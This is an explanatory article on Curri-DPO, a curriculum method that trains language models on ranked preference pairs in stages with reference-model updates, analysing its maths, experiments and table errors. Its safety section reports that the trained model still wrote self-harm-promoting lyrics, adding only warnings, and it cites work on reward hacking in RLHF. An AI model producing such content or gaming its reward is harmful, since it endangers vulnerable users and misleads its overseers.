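# Curri-DPO: curriculum learning over ranked preference pairs for language model alignment

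## What problem does Curri-DPO address?

Curri-DPO is a method for training language models on judgments about which of two answers is better. Five researchers at the software company ServiceNow developed it in 2024. It builds on a widely used training method called direct preference optimization (DPO), and "Curri" is short for "curriculum." Standard DPO usually trains on one pair of answers for each prompt, while Curri-DPO trains on several in stages, starting with the pairs whose answers differ most in quality. The researchers reported that this improved scores on chat benchmarks.

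The method's name has two spellings. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) posted their paper as *Curry-DPO* on 12 March 2024 and revised it on 8 November. The version in the Findings of EMNLP 2024, titled *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, uses "Curri-DPO". ServiceNow's publication page still uses "Curry-DPO".

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model trained only on large amounts of text can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer requests the way users would like. Developers usually begin to fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good example answers to a set of prompts and produces what is called the SFT model. Good examples are expensive to collect, though, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier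 to compare two answers than to write an expert one. Preference training therefore uses comparisons. Each item in the data contains a prompt and a preference pair, which is two responses with the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected".

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how they come about. Most work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

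$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give even odds. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the judge prefers it about 73% of the time; if it is higher by 3, about 95%.

Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high reward, subtracting a penalty as the model drifted away from its starting point. This works, but it is complicated and means running several large models together. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. The penalized problem has an exact solution, in which the best possible model $\pi^*$ takes the probability that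 the starting model gives each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning that equation around expresses the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimize directly on preference pairs. It is easiest to read with a shorthand, $h_\theta$, for how much more likely the model in training makes a response than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale:

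$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l) \big) \Big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
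- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to the same response. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. A larger $\beta$ holds the trained model closer to the reference model.

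The loss has no separate penalty term because the constraint enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. The quantity $\beta\, h_\theta(x,y)$ acts as an implicit reward, which is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model and negative when training has made it less likely. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected response's.

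At the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets the same weight, regardless of the quality of its two responses. The weights then diverge because the gradient scales each pair by $\sigma$ applied to the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. A pair that the model orders wrongly gets a large weight, while a pair that it already orders correctly by a wide margin gets almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

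DPO's formula takes into account which response in a pair is better, but not how much better, because it doesn't include quality scores.

### Four rated responses, one pair used

That would matter little if datasets held only bare comparisons. Several hold more, and the two in the Curri-DPO experiments are good examples.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored all four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In separate requests, one per response, GPT-4 wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

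Cui and colleagues trained reward models on each of the two kinds of score and tested them against human preferences. The models trained on overall scores did about as well as the others on three test sets but worse on the fourth, with 62.0% accuracy against 65.2%. One explanation they offer is that GPT-4 may apply inconsistent standards when it rates responses one by one. Pattnaik and colleagues rank UltraFeedback responses by the overall score, so some of the differences they rely on may be noise from this inconsistency.

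*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, produced by more than 13,500 volunteers rather than by models. Each conversation is a tree. A volunteer writes an opening prompt, others write competing replies, and each reply can lead to further prompts and replies. Volunteers also rank the competing replies, and a voting procedure merges their rankings into one. The merged ranking doesn't show how much better one reply is than another.

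The common way of preparing such data for DPO leaves much of it unused. To train the chat model Zephyr-7B, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023, *Zephyr*) took the UltraFeedback response with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. This left two of the four responses to every prompt unused, or roughly 128,000 responses that GPT-4 had already rated. Four responses make six possible pairs, and Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs in the whole dataset, so a single pair per prompt uses less than a fifth of them.

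Ranking responses by order alone also discards the size of the quality differences between them. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two lists of three responses. One has quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and the other has 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A method that uses only order treats the lists identically, although the first contains one excellent and one terrible response and the second contains three nearly interchangeable ones.

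Pattnaik and colleagues treat the extra pairs as data augmentation, which provides more training material from the same prompts. They use the rating gap, the difference in quality score between the chosen and rejected responses, to decide when the model sees each pair.

### Ranked lists before Curri-DPO

Other researchers had already trained models on several ranked responses per prompt, mostly by changing the loss. RRHF, from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), penalizes the model whenever it gives a worse response a higher length-adjusted probability than a better one, and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. SLiC, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied to human preferences in *SLiC-HF*, takes pairs from a ranked set of candidates and requires the better response to lead by a fixed margin. LiPO scores the list as a whole and weights each pair by the quality labels and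 by where the model currently ranks the two responses. Curri-DPO keeps the pairwise DPO loss and changes which pairs the model is trained on and when.

Liu and colleagues ran DPO as a baseline on every pair from lists of eight responses, weighting each pair equally, so Pattnaik and colleagues overstate when they write that none of these works applied standard DPO to multiple preference pairs. Liu and colleagues also found that most of the losses they tried, including DPO, worked better with lists of more than two responses. Their paper appeared a month before Curri-DPO, and Pattnaik and colleagues treat it as concurrent work. The new parts of Curri-DPO are therefore the ordering of the pairs and the division of training into stages.

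The LiPO experiments also suggest what a method might lose by keeping the pairwise loss. Rafailov and colleagues had derived a version of DPO for whole rankings, but it did no better than the pairwise version in a test on summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model preferred its summaries to the reference texts 88.3% of the time, against 88.5% for pairwise DPO. LiPO's own loss, which also uses the quality labels, reached 90.6%. Human raters saw a larger difference, picking the LiPO summary as the best of three in 40% of cases and the pairwise DPO summary in 19%. So a ranked list seems to contain useful information beyond its order, and a method that keeps the DPO loss has to use that information in some other way.

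### Easy pairs first

Pattnaik and colleagues use curriculum learning, which means showing a model its training examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. The idea draws on animal training, where a trainer rewards small steps towards a difficult behaviour, and on a 1993 study by Jeffrey Elman, who taught a small neural network a simple grammar by starting with a limited network and expanding it. The standard formulation in machine learning comes from *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009).

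They define a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions. Let $P(z)$ be the full distribution of examples $z$ that the model should eventually master. At step $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, training draws examples from

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

where the weight $W_\lambda(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. Early on, the weights favour easy examples. No weight may fall as $\lambda$ grows, the variety of examples (formally, the entropy of $Q_\lambda$) must rise, and at $\lambda = 1$ every weight equals 1, so that the model ends on the full distribution.

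In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Training began with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. The networks that spent half of the 256 allotted passes through the data on the simple shapes made the fewest errors on new images. To check whether the improvement came only from seeing more examples, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse than the curriculum. Any gains from Curri-DPO could likewise come from extra data, since it adds pairs and orders them at the same time.

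Curri-DPO follows the main idea of this definition but not every detail. It drops the widest-gap pairs when their stage ends, whereas Bengio and colleagues keep easy examples in the training mix until the end. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) apply the same basic idea to image generators in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*. Their similarly named method, Curriculum DPO, adds harder pairs to the easier ones without discarding any.

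A curriculum needs a measure of difficulty, and Curri-DPO uses the gap between the two responses' ratings. Pattnaik and colleagues hypothesize that pairs with a wide gap are easier to learn from because a very good response is easy to distinguish from a very bad one, while responses of similar quality are harder to tell apart. Pairs with a narrow gap are also more likely to be mislabeled, since under the Bradley-Terry model the judge's choice is nearly random when two rewards are almost equal. Bengio and colleagues found a small benefit from training on clean examples in a toy problem with two overlapping classes. A linear classifier trained only on points from the correct side of the ideal boundary had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.1% for one trained on all points.

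There are also reasons for doubt. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that difficult examples can in principle be more informative than easy ones, and that later researchers had seriously questioned Elman's conclusions. Tunstall and colleagues, working with the same UltraFeedback data, chose not to always use the lowest-scored response as the rejected one, partly to make the DPO objective more challenging. A rating gap measures how far apart GPT-4 or a volunteer rated two responses, which need not match how hard the pair is for the model being trained. An SFT model may well assign a higher probability to a fluent but false answer than to a clumsy correct one, even if a judge would rate them far apart. Pattnaik and colleagues also tested an ordering that bases difficulty on the reference model's probabilities.

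## How does Curri-DPO build its pairs and train on them?

Curri-DPO turns the four ranked responses to each prompt into three preference pairs and trains on them in three stages. Pattnaik and colleagues label the responses R1 to R4, from the highest rated to the lowest. R1 is the chosen response in every pair, and each of the others is the rejected response once. Stage 1 uses the (R1, R4) pairs from all the prompts, stage 2 uses the (R1, R3) pairs, and stage 3 uses the (R1, R2) pairs. Each later stage starts from the model trained in the previous stage and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

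Suppose that GPT-4 gave the four responses to one prompt scores of 9, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 (invented scores). The prompt would then contribute these pairs:

| Stage | Chosen, rejected | Rating gap | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1, R4 | 9 − 2 = 7 | SFT model |
| 2 | R1, R3 | 9 − 4 = 5 | Model from stage 1 |
| 3 | R1, R2 | 9 − 6 = 3 | Model from stage 2 |

Because R1 appears in every pair, the gap never narrows when the rejected response ranks lower. The ranks alone therefore determine the order of the pairs, which is why the method also works on OpenAssistant, which has rankings but no scores.

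Curri-DPO leaves out the three pairs that don't contain R1. R2 therefore appears only as a rejected response, so the last stage trains the model away from an answer that may be nearly as good as R1. Pattnaik and colleagues tried all six pairs in six stages and judged the gains too small to justify the extra computation. They write the ranking with strict inequalities and give no rule for ties. If R1 and R2 have the same score, the ratings don't support labeling R1 as the better response.

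### The staged loss

Let $\pi_0$ be the SFT model, $\pi_k$ the model after stage $k$, and $\mathcal{D}_k$ the pairs for that stage. Stage $k$ minimizes the ordinary DPO loss with $\pi_{k-1}$ as the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_k}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_k)\big]$$

$$m_k = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{k-1}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{k-1}(y_l \mid x)}$$

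The quantity $m_k$ is the implicit margin. It measures how much more strongly the model in training favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
reference = SFT model
for rejected in [R4, R3, R2]:
    pairs = (prompt, R1, rejected) for every prompt
    shuffle pairs
    model = trainable copy of reference
    train model on pairs with the DPO loss, keeping reference frozen
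    reference = model
return model
```

### What a reference update changes

Pattnaik and colleagues do not report their value of $\beta$. Li and Zhang (2025) used 0.1 when they reran the method in *2D-Curri-DPO*, which added a measure of prompt difficulty. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) also used 0.1 in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, which applied the method to safety training. The same value serves here as an illustration.

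Suppose that stage 1 gives the (R1, R3) pair a margin $m$ of 5, measured against the SFT model. The odds of R1 over R3 are then about 148 times what they were before training. If the SFT model remains the reference, $\beta m = 0.5$ and the pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. Its gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$, which scales the pair's influence on the next training step. If the stage 1 model becomes the reference, the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5.

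The loss jumps because the reference model has changed, not because the trained model has become worse. The trained model's parameters are the same immediately before and after the update, so it gives the same answers. But the update does change how the next stage trains. The gradient from the (R1, R3) pair is about a third larger than it would have been with the SFT model as reference. A pair that stage 1 had pushed in the wrong direction, to a margin of −5, would have had a weight of 0.622 and now also has a weight of 0.5. All pairs in the new stage begin with equal weight, as they do at the start of standard DPO, regardless of how earlier training changed their margins.

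Kumar and colleagues say the benefit is that the model can focus on each stage's pairs instead of relearning earlier ones. The penalized objective behind DPO suggests a related advantage. In stage 2 the penalty measures distance from the stage 1 model, so it discourages moving back towards the SFT model. With a fixed SFT reference, moving back would reduce the penalty.

### Why three stages loosen the tie to the SFT model

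Reference updates also have a cumulative effect, which Pattnaik and colleagues do not analyse. What follows is a derivation for an idealized case, not a finding of their paper. It starts from the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues use, in which the best model equals the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Assume that every stage reaches this optimum and that all three stages imply the same reward $r(x,y)$. Then

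$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_3 \propto \pi_2\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{3r/\beta}$$

Since $3r/\beta = r/(\beta/3)$, the final model is the one that a single run from the SFT model would reach with $\beta/3$, so three stages at $\beta = 0.1$ act like one run at about 0.033. If the SFT model assigns equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by 0.2, the better response has 88% of their combined probability after one stage and 99.8% after three. With a fixed SFT reference, all three stages would have the same optimum and the share would stay at 88%.

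*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) gives the general result for reinforcement learning that $K$ exact rounds equal one run with $\beta/K$. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, over such rounds, the expected reward never falls and the upper bound on its distance from the maximum after $t$ rounds is proportional to $1/t$. This guarantee applies to whatever reward the rounds optimize, so if that reward contains errors from GPT-4's ratings, the repeated reweighting amplifies them too.

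Real Curri-DPO training departs from the ideal case in two ways. First, each stage has different pairs and so implies a somewhat different reward, so the exponents add up to $(r_1 + r_2 + r_3)/\beta$ instead of $3r/\beta$. Second, each pair has a single fixed label, and its loss keeps falling however large its margin gets, so how far a stage moves the model depends largely on the learning rate and the number of updates. The derivation therefore gives the direction of the effect, but $\beta/3$ does not predict its size.

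Weakening the constraint that keeps the model close to its reference can itself improve results. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), two 7-billion-parameter models generally scored better on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 as this constraint weakened, until it became too weak. Some of the benefit of updating the reference could therefore come from a lower effective $\beta$. A single run with a smaller $\beta$ would test this, but Pattnaik and colleagues do not report one.

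Experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggest that this would not be the whole explanation. Resetting the reference and lowering $\beta$ had equivalent effects on the score from the reward model used in training, as the derivation predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. These experiments used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

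Li and Zhang argue that replacing the reference model after every stage may be too frequent. Their version estimates the model's KL divergence from its reference every 50 steps and replaces the reference only when the divergence exceeds 0.05.

### Three ways to score difficulty

The fixed order from (R1, R4) to (R1, R2) comes from GPT-4's overall scores for UltraFeedback and from the volunteers' rankings for OpenAssistant. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) points out that such ratings come with the dataset and need no further computation. A measure that depends on the model, by contrast, requires running the model on every response.

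The third score does depend on the model. The SFT model computes the log-probability of each response, and the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities determines the pair's place in the order. GPT-4 or the volunteers still decide which response is R1, but the order of the three pairs can vary by prompt. Suppose the SFT model gives R1, R2, R3 and R4 in the example log-probabilities of −120, −150, −125 and −140 (again invented). The differences are 30 for (R1, R2), 20 for (R1, R4) and 5 for (R1, R3). (R1, R2), the pair with the narrowest rating gap, would come first and (R1, R3) last.

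Pattnaik and colleagues justify this score with the intuition that a model can easily distinguish responses whose probabilities are far apart. This doesn't address pairs where the SFT model strongly favours the rejected response, so that the probabilities are far apart but in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives good reason to treat such pairs as hard. It includes a theorem that DPO has difficulty correcting pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, and examples from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The hard pairs in those examples were substantially longer than the easy ones. In the easy pairs, the chosen response was usually clearly better, which also gives some support to the rating gap as a measure of difficulty.

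Every additional word also lowers a response's total log-probability, so without a correction the score partly measures length. Pattnaik and colleagues mention no such correction.

All three scores rank pairs only within a prompt. Suppose a second prompt has responses with scores of 8, 7.5, 7 and 6. Its "easy" pair, 8 against 6, has a gap of 2, which is smaller than the gap of 3 in the first prompt's "hard" pair. Yet the model sees the easy pair in stage 1 and the hard pair in stage 3. Kumar and colleagues point this out and note that Curri-DPO shuffles the pairs within each stage because it can't compare difficulty across prompts. The curriculum therefore has only three steps, and the gaps in neighbouring stages overlap. But every stage covers the same prompts, so the mix of topics stays constant while the pairs become harder. Some later methods rank pairs across the whole dataset and lose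 this balance.

### Variants, settings and data

Pattnaik and colleagues test the parts of Curri-DPO with two reduced versions, both of which use the SFT model as the reference throughout. One keeps the three stages, while the other presents the same pairs in the same order in a single training run. They also use pooled training as another baseline.

| Version | Order of pairs | Training | Reference model |
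|---|---|---|---|
| Full Curri-DPO | Easy to hard | Three stages | Model from the previous stage |
| Fixed reference | Easy to hard | Three stages | SFT model |
| Single ordered run | Easy to hard | One run | SFT model |
| Pooled training | Random | One run | SFT model |

Comparing the first two rows should isolate the effect of the reference updates, and comparing the last two should isolate the effect of the order. The second comparison has a problem, however, because Pattnaik and colleagues describe the single-run models in their results section as trained on pooled, "randomly batched" pairs, which contradicts their own definition. If that description is correct, those models had no curriculum.

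Besides the division into stages, the two middle rows may also differ in the learning rate applied to hard pairs. The learning rate rises during the first 10% of training steps and then declines linearly. In a single ordered run, the hard pairs come last and get the lowest learning rates. Separate stages would normally restart the schedule and give hard pairs the same peak rate as easy ones, but the paper doesn't specify whether the schedule restarted.

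The main experiments use two models with 7 billion parameters. For UltraFeedback, Pattnaik and colleagues started with the SFT version of Zephyr-7B, from before its developers applied DPO. They trained it on pairs from 5,000 randomly selected prompts because they had found that using 10,000 made little difference. For OpenAssistant, they first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 10,000 of the top-ranked conversation samples. They then sampled 5,000 English conversations from a different part of the corpus and built preference pairs from the four best replies at each level of the conversation tree. They used a batch size of 32, a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and the Adam optimizer without weight decay.

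At that batch size, one pass through 5,000 pairs takes about 156 updates. The paper's wording suggests that Curri-DPO makes one pass per stage, whereas pooled training made three passes over all its pairs. If so, the pooled model trained on each pair three times and the Curri-DPO model trained on it once, so Curri-DPO did not have the advantage of more training.

Pattnaik and colleagues released their preference pairs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name Curriculum_DPO_preferences. Li and Zhang, who used the data in their own experiments, describe training sets of about 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts and 8,000 OpenAssistant prompts with their responses. The OpenAssistant figure exceeds the 5,000 sampled conversations, probably because one conversation can supply ranked replies at several levels.

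## What did the authors' experiments show, and which ingredient earned the gain?

In their 2024 experiments, Pattnaik and colleagues found that full Curri-DPO beat standard DPO on most tests. Their comparisons suggest that the gain came mainly from updating the reference model. The evidence that the easy-to-hard order matters is much weaker.

### The tests and the judge

GPT-4 judged all the main tests:

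- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight subject areas, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average.
- Vicuna bench has 80 single questions on topics such as writing, mathematics and common sense.
- The WizardLM test has 218 questions from a procedure that rewrites simple instructions into harder ones.
- The held-out tests consist of 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts and 242 OpenAssistant prompts that do not appear in the training data.

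On all of these except MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared two answers to the same question, one from the SFT model and one from the model under test, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The adjusted win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model won plus half the share it tied, so 50% means no improvement over the SFT model. GPT-4 never compared Curri-DPO's answers directly with those of standard DPO.

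GPT-4 also wrote the ratings behind the UltraFeedback pairs, so a high score for a model trained on them partly reflects how well it has learned GPT-4's preferences. The Mistral experiments are a partial check on this because their training labels come from volunteers. Answer length may also affect the scores. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Camels in a Changing Climate* that DPO on UltraFeedback increased the average answer length of a 13-billion-parameter model by more than a third. Pattnaik and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the length and order of the answers, but they report no answer lengths and do not mention repeating comparisons with the order swapped.

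### Results on Zephyr and Mistral

Besides their own versions of DPO, Pattnaik and colleagues compared Curri-DPO with two outside baselines. One is Zephyr-7B-DPO, the chat model that Tunstall and colleagues trained on one pair for each of 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The other is self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). SPIN needs no ratings because it treats an existing good answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. It then repeats the process with new answers from the updated model. The original SPIN experiments used 50,000 prompts from a different dataset, so for a fairer comparison, Pattnaik and colleagues reran SPIN on their own 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with R1 as the chosen response.

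These are the main results for Zephyr-7B. The last three columns give adjusted win rates in percent.

| Training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Curri-DPO | 7.43 | 90.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| DPO on (R1, R4) | 7.08 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| DPO on (R1, R3) | 7.14 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 82.9 |
| DPO on (R1, R2) | 6.84 | 88.1 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Pooled training, three pairs | 6.91 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
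| SPIN, third round | 7.04 | 90.0 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO, 64,000 prompts | 7.30 | 85.6 | 79.7 | 80.3 |

Every method improved on the SFT model's MT-Bench score of 6.28. Full Curri-DPO beat Zephyr-7B-DPO on all four tests with less data, using 15,000 pairs from 5,000 prompts. But that reduction in data does not depend on the curriculum, because DPO on 5,000 (R1, R4) pairs also beat Zephyr-7B-DPO on all three win rates.

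Mistral-7B started lower, at 5.11 on MT-Bench. Full Curri-DPO raised its score to 5.71, compared with 5.32 for DPO on (R1, R4) and 5.44 for pooled training. On the held-out OpenAssistant prompts, full Curri-DPO had a win rate of 75.9%, compared with 67.4% for DPO on (R1, R4) and 62.4% for pooled training. So the gain also appears when people supply the rankings, though GPT-4 is still the judge.

A score of 7.43 was strong for a 7-billion-parameter model in early 2024. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), ten preference-training methods averaged between 8.78 and 9.18 across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Differences in evaluation setup may account for part of the difference.

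### Where the claims and the tables disagree

Pattnaik and colleagues write in their abstract that Curri-DPO achieved the highest win rate on Vicuna, at 90.7%. But their table shows higher rates for DPO on (R1, R4), at 93.2%, and for Curri-DPO with log-probability ordering, at 91.8%. They acknowledge the (R1, R4) result later in the paper. The gap between 93.2% and 90.7% is two questions out of 80, which is weak evidence about which method is better.

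They also write that all four staged variants beat every single-pair baseline on MT-Bench, WizardLM and UltraFeedback. For Zephyr, only the full method with GPT-4 ordering did so. For example, the same method without reference updates scored 6.94 on MT-Bench, while DPO on (R1, R4) scored 7.08.

When each pair was used on its own, (R1, R3) beat (R1, R4) on MT-Bench for both models, with 7.14 against 7.08 on Zephyr and 5.42 against 5.32 on Mistral. This conflicts with the paper's claim that the pair with the widest rating gap, (R1, R4), gives the best results. The tables do support its claim that (R1, R2) gives the worst, since that pair came last of the three on every test for both models. This makes it more surprising that a method ending with (R1, R2) does best.

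Pattnaik and colleagues say the reported gain of "up to 7.5%" is on WizardLM, comparing Curri-DPO with DPO on (R1, R4) for Mistral, but the published table shows a difference of 12.3 points (81.8% against 69.5%). On Zephyr, the difference is 3.7 points.

The 7.5-point figure comes from the first version of the paper, from March 2024, in which Pattnaik and colleagues report that DPO on (R1, R4) scored 69.5% on Vicuna and 74.3% on WizardLM. Subtracting 74.3 from 81.8 gives 7.5. The published table swaps the values in these two columns for the single-pair, pooled and single-run models but not for the staged models, so the column labels must be wrong for at least one group.

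It is not clear which group that is. In the limitations section of the March version, Pattnaik and colleagues report 69.1% on WizardLM and 78.2% on Vicuna for a similar method. These values would fit the March table better if its two column headings were reversed. Whichever heading order is right, applying it to every row gives Curri-DPO a gain of 7.5 points on one test and 1.4 on the other. The labelling error probably produced both the 12.3-point gain and the apparent 3.4-point loss to (R1, R4) on Vicuna.

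### How much of the difference could be noise?

Pattnaik and colleagues report that MT-Bench scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04 and that reruns changed Vicuna and WizardLM results by at most two cases. They don't say whether they repeated the training or only the evaluation. Rerunning the evaluation measures GPT-4's inconsistency, but not how much the results depend on the choice of questions or on chance during training.

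If we treat the questions as independent and ignore ties, the choice of questions gives the difference between full Curri-DPO and DPO on (R1, R4) a standard error of roughly 3.4 points on WizardLM and 1.6 points on UltraFeedback. Curri-DPO's lead of 3.7 points on WizardLM is therefore only about one standard error, while its lead of 5.0 points on UltraFeedback is about three. Its lead over pooled training on WizardLM is clearer, at 12.4 points, or more than three standard errors.

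The UltraFeedback result has a different problem. Stage 1 of Curri-DPO is nominally the same training as DPO on (R1, R4), since both start from the SFT model and use the same pairs and loss. Their MT-Bench scores are almost equal, at 7.06 and 7.08, but their UltraFeedback win rates are 77.2% and 82.9%. That 5.7-point difference is larger than the gain credited to the whole method, and sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The single-pair baseline may have made more passes through its data, but the paper doesn't report how many it made. Kumar and colleagues later avoided this uncertainty by training Curri-DPO and standard DPO for the same number of steps.

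MT-Bench scores are also imprecise. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* reports 5.94 for the same SFT model that scored 6.28 in the Curri-DPO experiments. The 0.34 difference is almost as large as Curri-DPO's 0.35 lead over DPO on (R1, R4). Scores from one laboratory should be more comparable, but they can vary too. *SimPO* (2024), a paper on another preference-training method, found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and attributed small differences to randomness, probably because the benchmark has few questions and scores each answer alone. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025), the same model often received different scores on the same question.

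### Safety and classification

Pattnaik and colleagues also compared the full method with DPO trained on (R1, R4), using prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4 judged the answers only on safety. Curri-DPO's adjusted win rate against the SFT model was 69.0%, compared with 59.4% for DPO. A win means that an answer was less harmful than the SFT model's, so a winning answer could still be harmful. The paper does not give the number of prompts, so the sampling error is unknown.

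Two other tests measured how accurately the models recognize unsafe text, which is a different skill from answering it safely. On ProsocialDialogue, where a model must assign each user message to one of five safety classes, accuracy rose from 52.9% with DPO to 65.5% with Curri-DPO. On a set of toxic comments, it rose only from 54.1% to 55.3%, and the SFT model already scored 55.1%.

The paper's examples show the limits of the improvement. When asked for song lyrics that promote self-harm, the Curri-DPO model added warnings and crisis line details, but it still wrote the lyrics. It refused a similar request for a message. Pattnaik and colleagues warn that the model can still produce harmful answers and should be used with caution.

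### Separating the ingredients

The full method differs from DPO on (R1, R4) in four ways: it uses more pairs, orders them, divides training into stages and updates the reference model. Each row below adds one more of these changes and shows the resulting difference in the Zephyr scores, with win rates in percentage points.

| Change | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
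| Add (R1, R3) and (R1, R2), all pooled | −0.17 | −8.9 | −8.7 | −3.6 |
| Order the pairs in a single run | +0.13 | −9.7 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Divide the run into three stages | −0.10 | +10.4 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Update the reference model | +0.49 | +5.7 | +5.5 | +4.7 |
| Total | +0.35 | −2.5 | +3.7 | +5.0 |

Pooled training did worse than DPO on the (R1, R4) pair in every test for Zephyr and in three of four for Mistral. This rules out the simplest data augmentation explanation, that any gain comes from having more pairs.

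Ordering the pairs didn't help much either. The single ordered run did worse than pooled training on three of the four Zephyr tests, and the Mistral results were mixed. But this comparison is doubtful because the paper contradicts itself on whether the single run was ordered or randomly batched. If it was randomly batched, the 9.7-point drop on Vicuna is a difference between two runs with essentially the same design, and the noise is larger than the reported reruns suggest.

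Dividing training into stages raised all three win rates on Zephyr. But the single-run scores were so low that the staged version with a fixed reference only roughly matched DPO on (R1, R4), scoring 0.3 points higher on UltraFeedback and lower on the other three tests. Restarting the learning rate could explain part of the improvement over the single run.

Curri-DPO's lead comes from updating the reference model, which also improved scores more consistently than the other ingredients. Pattnaik and colleagues tried the updates with two models and two ways of ordering the pairs, which gives 16 comparisons across the four tests. Scores rose in 14 of them, and one of the two exceptions was a drop of only 0.3 points on Vicuna for Mistral.

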